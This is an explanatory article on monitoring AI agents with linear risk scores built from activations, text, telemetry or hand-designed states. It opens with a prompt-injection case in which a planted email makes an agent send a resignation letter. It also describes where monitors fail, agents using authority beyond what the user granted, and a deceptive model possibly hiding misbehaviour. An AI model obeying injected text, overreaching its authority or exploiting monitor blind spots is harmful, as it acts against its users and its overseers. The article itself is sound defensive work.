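# Scoring an AI agent's risk by projecting its state onto a few directions

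## What a projected risk score is

A projected risk score is a number that estimates how likely an AI agent is to be doing something unsafe. An AI agent is a large language model with access to tools that let it browse, type, send mail or run commands for a user over many steps. A monitoring program turns part of what the agent is doing into a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the total is high enough, the program raises an alarm, and a person or a program that uses more computation takes a closer look. Engineers use such scores because they take little enough computation to calculate at every step of every task.

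### An email that takes over an agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on a computer-use agent, which clicks and types in a browser or on a desktop. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent finds the planted email, takes the instructions as genuine, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

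This is a prompt injection: an attacker puts instructions in content that the agent processes, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. OpenAI found this one using its own automated attacker, a model trained to find such weaknesses, so nobody lost a job over it. Real attackers are trying similar things. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

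A monitor has to detect the problem after the agent reads the email and before it sends the letter. A person reading the agent's text would easily notice it, because the subject changes from holidays to resignation and the letter is addressed to the chief executive, whom the user never mentioned. But checking every step of every agent this way is difficult.

### The cost of a second reader

The obvious substitute for the person is a second large language model that reads along and judges each step. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. An agent's judge has to process a lot of text, because it needs the history to assess the latest step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).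 A judge that rereads the whole history at each step processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens to supervise 50,000. Caching earlier text reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it.

Checking with a language model also makes the user wait. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) assumes that a language model takes about one second to check one email, web page or other tool output. At that speed, a million tool outputs would take about 278 hours to check.

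A weighted sum over 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, while a language model with 8 billion parameters performs on the order of 16 billion operations for each token it processes. Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) timed one projection at 0.28 milliseconds in *ProjGuard*, a monitor of this type for computer-use agents. At that speed, a million projections would take less than five minutes.

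A projected score is less accurate than more elaborate methods. Kramár and colleagues got error rates close to those of prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but they used probes more elaborate than a single weighted sum. Their plain linear probe, averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, had a weighted test error of 6.18%, against 2.64% for the probe they selected. Builders therefore often use the projected score as a first filter and send only the suspicious cases to a language model, an arrangement called a cascade.

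### From state to alarm

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last. Many papers call this a "trajectory". For example, everything from the request for an out-of-office reply to the resignation letter is one run. A step is one round of reading, responding and acting, such as opening the inbox.

An agent's state at each step is everything about it that someone could measure. This includes the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text, such as the 4,096 values that one layer might produce for the last word of the planted email. The state also includes telemetry, which the software around the agent records without looking inside the model, such as the fact that the agent clicked "Send" and took 2.3 seconds to do so. The text that the agent has written so far is also part of the state.

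The monitor cannot weigh all of this, so its builder picks some part and turns it into a feature vector, *x*, a list of numbers of fixed length. Then comes the projection:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The weights *w* are the direction, with one weight per feature, and *b* is an offset that shifts every result by the same amount. The builder fits *w* and *b* to past steps that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. The word "projection" comes from geometry. If each step is a point in a space with one axis per feature, *w* is an arrow in that space, and w·x is the point's position along the arrow multiplied by the arrow's length. That length is the same for all points, so it does not affect their order.

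Many monitors then map z to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and use the result as the risk score. The score looks like a probability, but treating it as one is justified only after comparing it with how often cases at that score turn out unsafe. Finally, the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold and otherwise lets the agent continue.

An example with three features can be worked by hand. The features and weights here are invented:

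- x₁ is the number of addressees in the agent's draft whom the user did not name, with weight 1.5.
- x₂ is the number of commands in the email that the agent has just read, with weight 0.8.
- x₃ is the share of the words in the user's request that recur in the agent's latest text, with weight −4.0. The weight is negative because an agent that keeps to the subject is less worrying.

The offset is −1.0 and the threshold is a risk score of 0.6. When the agent has read the planted email and starts on the resignation letter, there is one unexpected addressee, the email contains two commands, and a quarter of the request's words recur. So z = 1.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 − 4.0 × 0.25 − 1.0 = 1.1, and the logistic function converts this to a risk score of 0.75.

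| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | z | Risk score | Alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting the out-of-office reply | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −4.0 | 0.02 | no |
| Drafting the resignation letter | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.75 | yes |
| Forwarding an invoice to the accountant, as the user wanted | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.57 | no |

The invoice is harmless but only narrowly avoids an alarm, and it would have set one off with a threshold of 0.5. If the email with the invoice had contained two commands, its three features would exactly match those of the resignation letter, and no choice of weights or threshold could separate the two.

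The arithmetic dates back to at least 1936, when Ronald Fisher published the linear discriminant, a recipe for the weights that best separate two groups of measurements. Kramár and colleagues credit Alain and Bengio (2016) with the linear probe, which is one direction plus an offset, trained on a neural network's activations. AI companies now run probes in their products. Google uses them to screen requests to Gemini for misuse, and Anthropic uses them to check for injections in the tool results that its Claude models read.

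### Measuring whether the alarms are any good

Take 10,000 steps, of which 100 are unsafe. A monitor raises 194 alarms, 95 of them on unsafe steps and 99 on safe ones.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are unsafe | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Recall | Share of unsafe cases that raise an alarm | 95 of 100, or 95% |
| False alarm rate | Share of safe cases that raise an alarm | 99 of 9,900, or 1% |
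| Precision | Share of alarms that are unsafe cases | 95 of 194, or 49% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one; 0.5 is chance | Unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.5, safe ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1; the unsafe case is higher in 5 of 6 pairs, so 0.83 |
| Calibration set | Labelled cases kept out of fitting and used only to set the threshold | 1,000 other steps, on which the builder looks for the score that only 1% of safe steps exceed |

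If 1% of steps are unsafe and a risk score has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, about half of its alarms are false. If only 0.1% of steps are unsafe, precision falls to about 9% at the same recall and false alarm rate. When they estimate costs, Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, which they say is higher than existing estimates for web pages.

All of these shares depend on what counts as one case. Over a long run, a false alarm rate of 1% per step produces many more false alarms than a rate of 1% per run, because every step can trigger one.

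### Harmful request, unsafe action, failed task

Two risk scores can have the same formula but predict different things if they were fitted to data with different labels. People building monitors for agents confuse three kinds of score in particular.

Whether a request is harmful depends on what the user asks for. The probes of Kramár and colleagues are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their data, "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" counts as harmful, while a question about how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 counts as benign. Even with this narrow definition, harmful requests are hard to separate from harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and finds that a harmful request can score above its partner but below a harmless request from another pair. Lowering the threshold to catch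 more harmful requests can therefore also block more harmless ones. The paper considers only the request as expressed, not whether the person has bad intentions or permission to do security work.

An agent can take an unsafe action in response to a harmless request. *SEAM* (2026) presents extreme cases, in which the instruction and each screen are harmless and the harm appears only when the agent combines them. For example, one page might mention a person's allergy and another might list the ingredients of the meal the agent is about to order. A score for harmful requests should be low on all of these tasks, because the requests are harmless. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) also separates the request from the action when grading computer-use agents. Its grader counts a harmful act as the agent's own unintended behaviour only after checking that the user did not ask for it.

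An agent can fail a task, meaning that the user does not get what they wanted, without behaving unsafely. In the tests of Contreras and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5.2 without a monitor completed 59% of its tasks and behaved unsafely in 16% of runs. Those figures add up to 75%, so at least a quarter of the runs failed without any recorded unsafe behavior. An agent can also complete a task unsafely. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) describe an agent that does its job with a tool that reaches the user's whole account, when one limited to a single folder would have been enough. This is unsafe because the agent has used more authority than the user granted.

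| Case | Harmful request? | Unsafe action? | Failed task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sends a resignation letter in place of an out-of-office reply | no | yes | yes |
| A user asks for help with a cyberattack and the agent refuses | yes | no | yes |
| The agent files a document but gives itself access to the whole account | no | yes | no |
| The agent gets lost in a settings menu and gives up | no | no | yes |

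Many injection monitors predict none of the three. Kale and Vishwanath label whether the agent has just read injected text, and their agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs with the main attack format. A perfect detector of injected text would also raise alarms in the 70–91% of these runs in which the agent did not do what the attacker wanted. Such a detector may be fine as a first filter, but its alarm rate does not measure how often agents misbehave. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, also predict exposure, and they point out that a model may represent a risk internally and still make the unsafe tool call.

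A score is valid only for the target its builders trained and tested it on. An AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests is no evidence that the same score would have stopped the resignation letter, because the request in that case was a harmless one for an out-of-office reply. Builders need labels on actions to stop the letter and labels on outcomes to detect when agents get stuck.

Li and Zhao doubt that labels on actions are enough. They argue that whether a command such as delete_user(7731) is harmful depends on how the authority it uses relates to the authority the user granted, rather than on the command itself, and that the model has no access to what the user granted. In their view, no function of the agent's output can settle whether an action is safe, which would rule out any weighted sum over that output. This goes too far for the resignation letter, because the user's request is in the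 context and permission to draft an out-of-office reply plainly does not extend to resigning. The argument is stronger when the limits of the agent's authority are set by a company policy or known only to the user, because a monitor can then detect only surface signs of overreach unless its builder includes some record of what the user allowed in the feature vector.

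## Choosing which part of the agent's state to measure

A projection can only use what is in the feature vector. If the features are the times between clicks, no choice of weights will reveal that the agent is writing a resignation letter. Builders take features from four sources: the model's activations, the text the agent writes, telemetry from the software around it, and short, hand-designed summaries of the agent's situation.

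### Activations

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, updates the list and passes it to the next layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per list computes about 131 million activations when it reads a 1,000-token email. The builder of a risk score therefore usually picks one layer and one token and uses those 4,096 activations as the feature vector.

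The choice of layer matters because early layers mostly reflect the words themselves. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, fitted linear probes at several depths of six models to detect instructions planted in a document. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.83 at the first layer and at least 0.989 at layer 15 in every model. In the largest model, the 80-layer Llama-3 70B, the AUROC fell to 0.93 in the last layers.

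A probe at an early layer can reach a high AUROC by relying on wording. In one test, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared planted commands, such as "please answer: what's the capital of France?", with harmless documents that contained the same question as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering: …"). On the small model Phi-3 3.8B, the layer 7 probe's score fell from 0.997 on the main test to 0.577 on this one, barely better than chance. The layer 23 probe scored 0.997 on this test.

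The best layer to measure varies by model. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong and colleagues got the best results at layer 2 of 32 in one model, 18 of 64 in another and 38 of 78 in a third. They chose these layers using test scores, which slightly inflates the reported results, and they recommend that builders try all layers on a small held-out set. A peak as early as layer 2 also calls for a test like the one with the capital of France. Kale and Vishwanath found that most layers scored close to 1.0 on held-out data, so they chose the layer nearest the middle of the model from those within 0.005 of the best score.

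Researchers usually measure activations at the last token before the agent's reply. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole input. Dong and colleagues tried other positions in two models and found the signal strongest around the marker that opens the agent's turn. The signal often persisted after the agent had reasoned but weakened once the agent had written its tool call.

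That position works for detecting whether the agent has read an injection, but it may be too early to predict whether the agent will obey it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) concludes that agents that reason before acting decide to follow an injection while reasoning, not while reading it. To predict the unsafe action, a builder should therefore also test tokens from the reasoning.

Whoever runs the model can read its activations with almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The monitor copies one list of numbers and calculates one weighted sum. A customer who uses the model through an API (an interface that accepts text and returns text) can't build this monitor because they don't receive the activations.

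However, a customer can feed the agent's transcript to a small open model and read that model's activations. Dong and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on transcripts from other models. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detected injections about as well as each agent's own probe. This method requires a full pass of the small model over the text, and it can't reveal anything about the agent that isn't in the transcript.

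### Raw activations, sparse features and prompted probes

Builders can also process activations before projecting them, or change the model's input. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared these options at OpenAI on an earlier version of ChatGPT-4o. Their baseline was a probe on the last token's raw activations.

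For the second option, Tillman and Mossing used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which almost all entries are zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original list from the long one. Single entries often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as insults. The long list had about 512,000 entries, of which 64 were active per token, and the autoencoder was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. For each passage, Tillman and Mossing took each entry's highest value across all tokens. They then kept the 1,000 entries whose averages differed most between the two classes.

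The third option, prompted probing, adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and reads the raw activations at the last token of the question. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token.

They tested all three on detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, detecting wrong answers in 10,000 pairs of factual questions and answers, and telling positive from negative reviews in a set of about 10,000 film reviews. They trained the probes on 80% of each set and tested them on the rest. A layer about 75% of the way through the model worked best.

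Prompted probing generally had the highest AUROC when there were few training examples. With many examples, the sparse autoencoder features about matched it, and both generally beat raw activations. For harassment, a probe using only ten autoencoder features was competitive when training data was plentiful. Asking the model and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" worked well without training data, but probes could beat this method given enough examples, most clearly on wrong answers.

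Tillman and Mossing tested how well each method transferred from English training data to other languages, and from one conversation format to another. Sparse features transferred worse than raw activations in two of four comparisons, while prompted probing transferred at least as well as raw activations in all four.

None of the data came from agents at work, so the ranking may not hold for an agent 30 steps into a task. Prompted probing also needs another pass over the text, although several questions can share most of that pass if they come after the text. A question about misbehaviour could lead a deceptive model to hide it, whereas a probe on activations the model computes anyway adds no such cue.

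### Activations before and after outside text

Abdelnabi and colleagues used differences between activations to detect "task drift", a change in the model's apparent task. They ran the model on the user's request alone and recorded the last token's activations, then ran it on the request plus a document and subtracted the first activations from the second. The subtraction removes much of the large variation between requests and leaves the effect of the document.

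The dataset had more than 500,000 examples, each pairing a request with a paragraph that either did or did not contain a planted task. The planted tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test data included malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A linear probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every model. On a harder private set of about 13,000 cases, the probe scored 0.934 without retraining, compared with 0.959 for a commercial classifier trained on similar data. Retraining raised the probe's score to 0.989.

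The differences were about as large when the model ignored the planted task as when it carried it out, so this method, too, detects exposure to the task. It needs two passes, one of them short. Abdelnabi and colleagues usually added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, but in a preliminary test on one model, single-layer probes worked equally well without that prompt.

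Several groups dropped the subtraction in 2025 and 2026. Kale and Vishwanath's list of 2025 methods includes PIShield, which classifies the model's internal states directly, and Attention Tracker, which follows the parts of the model whose attention shifts to an injected instruction. Dong and colleagues studied agents that call tools over many turns. They read the activations from one ordinary pass and tested eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Their probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions that did not appear in training. For one model, training on 256 examples was enough to score 0.909.

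Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined how much of such scores comes from the injection. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, they probed an agent replaying 80 recorded web tasks. For instructions planted in text, the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771, depending on where the text was. A logistic regression that used only four numbers and had no access to the model scored 1.000. One of the four was the difference in length between the prompt and the same prompt without the attack. A deployed monitor would not have that number, so the regression is useless as a monitor, but its score shows that length alone could separate the test data.

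Kale and Vishwanath tried to detect injection attacks using only seven numbers that a deployed monitor would have: the step number, counts of messages and tool outputs, whether the latest message was a tool output, and three text lengths. These scored 0.91–0.98 on the usual test, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00. The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the attack. The score from the seven numbers fell to 0.65–0.75, while standard probes kept a median of 0.87 in applications they had been trained on. So activations do carry information about the injection, but less than the probes' scores on the usual test suggest.

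### The agent's text

Anyone who can run an agent can usually read what it writes, even through an API. ProjGuard, for example, takes its features from the agent's response text. The simplest way to turn text into numbers is to count words. The builder gives every word in the training data a position in the feature vector and counts how often it occurs in the text being scored. A common refinement, TF-IDF, lowers the counts of words that occur in most texts and raises those of rare ones. The projection then has one weight per word.

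*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its activation probes against this method. The paper's best text classifier counted sequences of three to five characters within words instead of whole words.

Agents constantly produce words that no list contains, such as file names and web addresses. Feature hashing avoids the list. A hash function turns any word into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by the length of the feature vector decides which position to increase by one. A toy hash function adds up the positions of a word's letters in the alphabet (a = 1, z = 26). With a feature vector of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, it gives:

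| Word | Sum of letters | Remainder after dividing by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 9 | 1 |
| resign | 72 | 0 |
| return | 96 | 0 |
| on | 29 | 5 |
| Friday | 63 | 7 |

"I resign on Friday" becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1). "I return on Friday", a likely line in an out-of-office reply, becomes the same list because "resign" and "return" both land in position 0. This is called a collision, and no choice of weights can give the two sentences different scores. Real systems use better hash functions and far more positions, but they still have collisions. With 10,000 different words and 4,096 positions, each position holds more than two words on average. Many systems use a second hash to decide whether a word adds one or subtracts one, so that the effects of collisions tend to cancel out over many words.

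Even without collisions, word counts reflect wording, not meaning. "Pay Alice, not Bob" and "Pay Bob, not Alice" have identical counts. "I quit" and "I resign" mean the same thing but share only "I", so a monitor trained on examples with "resign" but not "quit" learns nothing about "quit". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports strong results for TF-IDF on some safety benchmarks, especially where distinctive keywords appear in both the training and test data. Performance drops substantially when the researchers hold those keywords out of training. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation sets.

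Kale and Vishwanath compared the word-count filter and the probe on the same attacks, after adding harmless lookalikes to the training data of both. The filter was at least as good as the probe at distinguishing a moment with an attack from the same moment without it. In applications absent from training, the filter caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the probe caught 74%, when the threshold was set on each new application's own traffic. When the threshold was kept from the training applications, the filter caught only 38% and the probe caught 82%. Word counts are therefore a serious option when the builder can collect normal traffic from the application, but they work poorly if the monitor must be used in a new product from the first day.

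A language model that reads the text can judge more than its wording, but it uses much more compute and can still miss things that a probe detects. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares activation probes with language models that score each step of an agent's work for suspicion. In BashArena, an environment where agents run shell commands, its probe had a higher AUROC than every text-reading monitor on every agent, and higher recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

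Before using activations, a builder should check how well text alone predicts risk. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a rule that always guesses the most common label. Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest also comparing the probe with predictions based on step number and text length.

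### Telemetry

Whoever runs the software around the agent can collect telemetry, whichever company's model the agent uses. *CURA* (2026) relies on screenshots and records of the agent's API calls. *DriftNet* (2026) also works from the log of a run, so it can be applied to closed models, although it uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum. Most telemetry features, such as the number of steps or the time since the last click, take almost no computation.

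Telemetry works well for finding stuck agents. An agent lost in a settings menu keeps visiting the same screens and uses up steps without changing anything, and simple counts capture this. But counts and timings don't include the content of what an agent writes. They can show that it clicked "Send" after 2.3 seconds, but not whether the message was an out-of-office reply or a resignation letter.

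Telemetry can also produce excellent test scores because of how the benchmark was built. The seven telemetry numbers nearly matched the probes of Kale and Vishwanath mostly because the benchmark placed its injections at predictable moments, which attackers do not have to do. A faster server also changes timings, even when the agent behaves the same way.

### A state designed by hand

Instead of measuring many things and letting the fitting procedure sort them out, people can decide in advance which few facts matter. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, track three:

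- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a scale of none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials.
- Tool escalation is the most powerful ability it has used so far: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- Reversibility is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

The first two can only rise during a run, so the state still reflects what happened many steps ago. Twelve rules map its 60 possible combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Suppose an agent has to summarise customer feedback for a team. It reads customer records, which makes the state mild, and saves them to a file, which leaves it mild. Then it emails them out, which makes the state violated because the run now combines sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action. A monitor that checks each step separately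 might not flag any of them.

Dhodapkar and Pishori then estimate how often agents move between levels, using a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current level. An agent at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of becoming elevated and a 13% chance of a violation. At the elevated level, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of being mild is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24. Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor looks up this probability, using a separate chain for each kind of task, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

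The experiment used 40 simulated tasks with Claude Sonnet and produced 357 runs, 72 of which formed the test set. The monitor caught 94.7% of the runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model judging single steps caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. Each lookup took less than a microsecond.

The kind of task may explain most of this result. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that flagged only the research and communication runs and the data-handling runs, and flagged all of them, would catch 97% of the violations with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The monitor uses the kind of task, which the language model judge was not given. For data handling, the estimated chance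 of a violation within five steps was at least 56% at every level, so a threshold of 50% would flag all of those runs.

The labels are also a problem because they come from the same rules as the state, and those rules are based on which tool the agent used, not what it sent. An agent that removes all personal details before emailing a summary can still be labeled as leaking data. The monitor has therefore learned to predict what its designers defined as a violation, which only partly overlaps with harm.

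Designing the state by hand still has advantages. A person can read the reason for an alarm from the state, the method works with closed models, and its prediction accuracy levelled off after about 200 runs. A builder who wants a projected score can also use the three dimensions as features in a weighted sum.

However, the monitor cannot respond to anything its designers left out. For example, if the inbox counts as internal data, an agent that reads it and sends the resignation letter reaches only the mild level, the same level as an agent that sends a reply the user wanted. Designers can also include more than they need for prediction. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data exposure, the model's accuracy at predicting the next state rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They kept it because without it the rules could not distinguish running code on public data from running code with credentials.

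Other fields need other dimensions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) has experts choose yes-or-no questions about the agent's state. For a household robot, these include whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. When a similar chain predicted danger, the monitor prompted the agent to reconsider, which cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the task completions. Experts have to choose new questions for each new field.

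### Access, then risk, then cost

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who can use it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Injected instructions and other signs that may never appear in the agent's text | Limits of authority that are not in the context; position and length can mislead it | Whoever runs the model | Almost nothing per step for a plain probe; an extra pass for prompted probing |
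| Agent's text | Suspicious subjects, names and commands | With word counts, paraphrases and word order; anything the agent does not write | Anyone who receives the output | Very low for word counts, high for a language model |
| Telemetry | Loops, delays, unusual sequences of actions | The content and purpose of an action | Whoever runs the agent's software | Very low |
| State designed by hand | Risks that build up over several steps | Everything outside the chosen dimensions | Whoever can log tool calls and label data | Very low per step, but expert time for each field |

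A builder should first check what access they have to the agent, because this can rule out some sources. A builder with only API access can choose among text, telemetry, a hand-designed state, and the activations of a small open model that reads the transcript.

The choice also depends on the kind of risk. Activations just before the reply are a good starting point for detecting injections. Detecting leaks that develop over several steps requires a state that records what the agent has accessed, and agents that get stuck are easiest to find in telemetry. To stop the resignation letter, the monitor needs features that relate the letter to the user's request, either from activations or from comparing the two texts.

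The builder can choose among the remaining sources by how much work they take to collect and process. If word counts and step numbers do as well as activations on realistic tests, the builder can use them and avoid depending on one model's internals. The builder can also combine sources, either in one feature vector or as separate scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, many combinations of a probe with a language model that reads the text did better than either alone. But Tillman and Mossing gained almost nothing by adding the model's own yes-or-no answer to a prompted probe. A second source is worth adding only if it catches cases that the first one misses.

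## Fitting the direction

Nobody can guess good weights for 4,096 activations, so builders compute them from recorded steps. The five common methods differ in the labels they require and in how they treat features that vary a lot for harmless reasons.

The formulas all use the average feature vector of the safe steps, m₀, the average feature vector of the unsafe steps, m₁, and a scatter matrix, S. The scatter matrix describes how much the features vary among steps of the same class. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries hold the covariances, which measure how far two features rise and fall together.

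### An example with two features

Suppose a monitor uses two invented features of the agent's latest text:

- x₁ is its length, in tens of words above or below the average safe step.
- x₂ is how far it strays from the subject of the user's request, in points above or below the average safe step.

The safe mean is therefore (0, 0). The unsafe mean is (3, 2), so unsafe texts are on average 30 words longer and two points further off the subject. In both classes, x₁ has a variance of 9, x₂ has a variance of 1, and the two variables are uncorrelated.

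For any weights (w₁, w₂), the mean scores of the two classes lie 3w₁ + 2w₂ apart, and the scores within each class have a variance of 9w₁² + w₂². The separation, d', is the gap divided by the standard deviation:

d' = (3w₁ + 2w₂) / √(9w₁² + w₂²)

Doubling both weights doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so only the ratio of the weights matters. Using only length gives 3/3 = 1.00, and using only straying from the subject gives 2/1 = 2.00. Length has the wider gap between the classes but is less useful because safe texts also vary a lot in length.

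### Difference of class means

The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

w = m₁ − m₀

In the example, w = (3, 2). The gap is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13, the variance is 9 × 9 + 1 × 4 = 85, and the separation is 13/√85 = 1.41. This is lower than the separation from x₂ alone because the method gives more weight to the noisier feature.

The result also depends on the units. If the builder counts length in single words, the means differ by 30 instead of 3, which increases the weight on length and lowers the separation to 1.00. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting avoids this. In the example, it raises the separation to 2.24, the highest any direction can achieve.

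The method needs relatively few labelled examples of each class, since it estimates only two averages. It does badly when features are correlated or when a few noisy features have large gaps between their class averages.

### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the method that Fisher published in 1936, corrects for the variation within the classes:

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

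S⁻¹ is the inverse of the scatter matrix. When the features are uncorrelated, multiplying by it divides each gap by that feature's variance. In the example, w = (3/9, 2/1) = (0.33, 2). The gap is now 1 + 4 = 5, the variance is also 1 + 4 = 5, and the separation is 5/√5 = 2.24. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) describes LDA as a difference of means after a change of coordinates that makes all features uncorrelated and equally variable. If the features are normally distributed and have the same scatter in both classes, the projection keeps all the information that helps tell the classes apart.

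Correlations can change the weights a lot. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 1.5 and LDA gives w = (0, 2). It ignores length, although unsafe texts are still 30 words longer, because each point off the subject now goes with 15 extra words even among safe texts. Unsafe texts are two points further off the subject, which accounts for all 30 words, so length adds no information.

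LDA needs labelled examples of both classes, and many more of them than the difference of means does, because it also has to estimate S. The number of distinct entries in S grows from three with two features to about 8.4 million with 4,096. Errors in S can greatly distort the fitted direction because LDA divides by variances. If the examples happen to vary very little in some direction, that direction gets a huge weight.

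### Logistic regression with a penalty

Logistic regression doesn't estimate S. It looks for weights and an offset that give high risk scores to the unsafe examples and low ones to the safe examples. With yᵢ = 1 for an unsafe example, yᵢ = 0 for a safe one and pᵢ for the risk score 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), it minimises

−Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The sum measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the weights. The builder chooses its strength, λ.

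With plenty of data from the example, half of it unsafe, and a weak penalty, the result is close to z = 0.33x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5, which has the same direction as LDA. The average unsafe step gets z = 2.5 and a risk score of 0.92. If only 1% of the training steps are unsafe, the offset falls to about −7.1 and the same step scores 0.11, but the direction and the ranking of the steps stay the same. An obviously unsafe step may therefore score low only because few of the training steps were unsafe.

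A very strong penalty turns the direction towards the difference of means, m₁ − m₀. The penalty keeps all weights near zero, so every example gets almost the same score, and moving the weights along m₁ − m₀ then improves the fit most. Carmichael and Marron prove a similar result for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between the classes. With classes of equal size and a strong enough penalty, its direction is exactly the difference of means. With unequal classes, the direction stays close to the difference of means, but the offset shifts so far that the classifier puts every case in the larger class. The direction is still good and works if the threshold is set separately, but a builder who looks only at the classifier's own decisions would discard it.

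Like LDA, the method needs examples of both classes. Its most obvious failure occurs when there is no penalty on large weights and some direction separates the fitting examples perfectly. Larger weights then always improve the fit, so they grow without limit and the risk scores go to 0 or 1. Builders can also fit the same kind of score by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used this approach, and some of its probes also learned how much each token should count.

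### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the data vary most:

w = the unit-length vector that maximises wᵀCw

Here C is the covariance matrix of all the steps together, and wᵀCw is the variance of their scores. In the example, if nearly all recorded steps are safe, the first principal axis is (1, 0), which measures only length, and the separation is 1.00. Even when half of the steps are unsafe, the axis tilts by only nine degrees and the separation rises to 1.10.

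A builder can run PCA on unlabelled traffic, but the largest source of variation in an agent's work is often harmless, such as the subject or length of the text. PCA also doesn't determine which end of the axis is dangerous, so the builder still needs a few labelled cases. Contreras and colleagues compared PCA with LDA when they built ProjGuard.

### Distance from safe behaviour

A builder with no unsafe examples can measure how unusual a step is compared with safe ones. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

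D(x) = √((x − m₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m₀))

In the example, D = √(x₁²/9 + x₂²), and the average unsafe step is √(1 + 4) = 2.24 from the safe mean. D is a distance, not a projection, so it has no preferred direction. A text 90 words shorter than average and exactly on the subject has a distance of 3, so it scores as more dangerous than the typical unsafe text.

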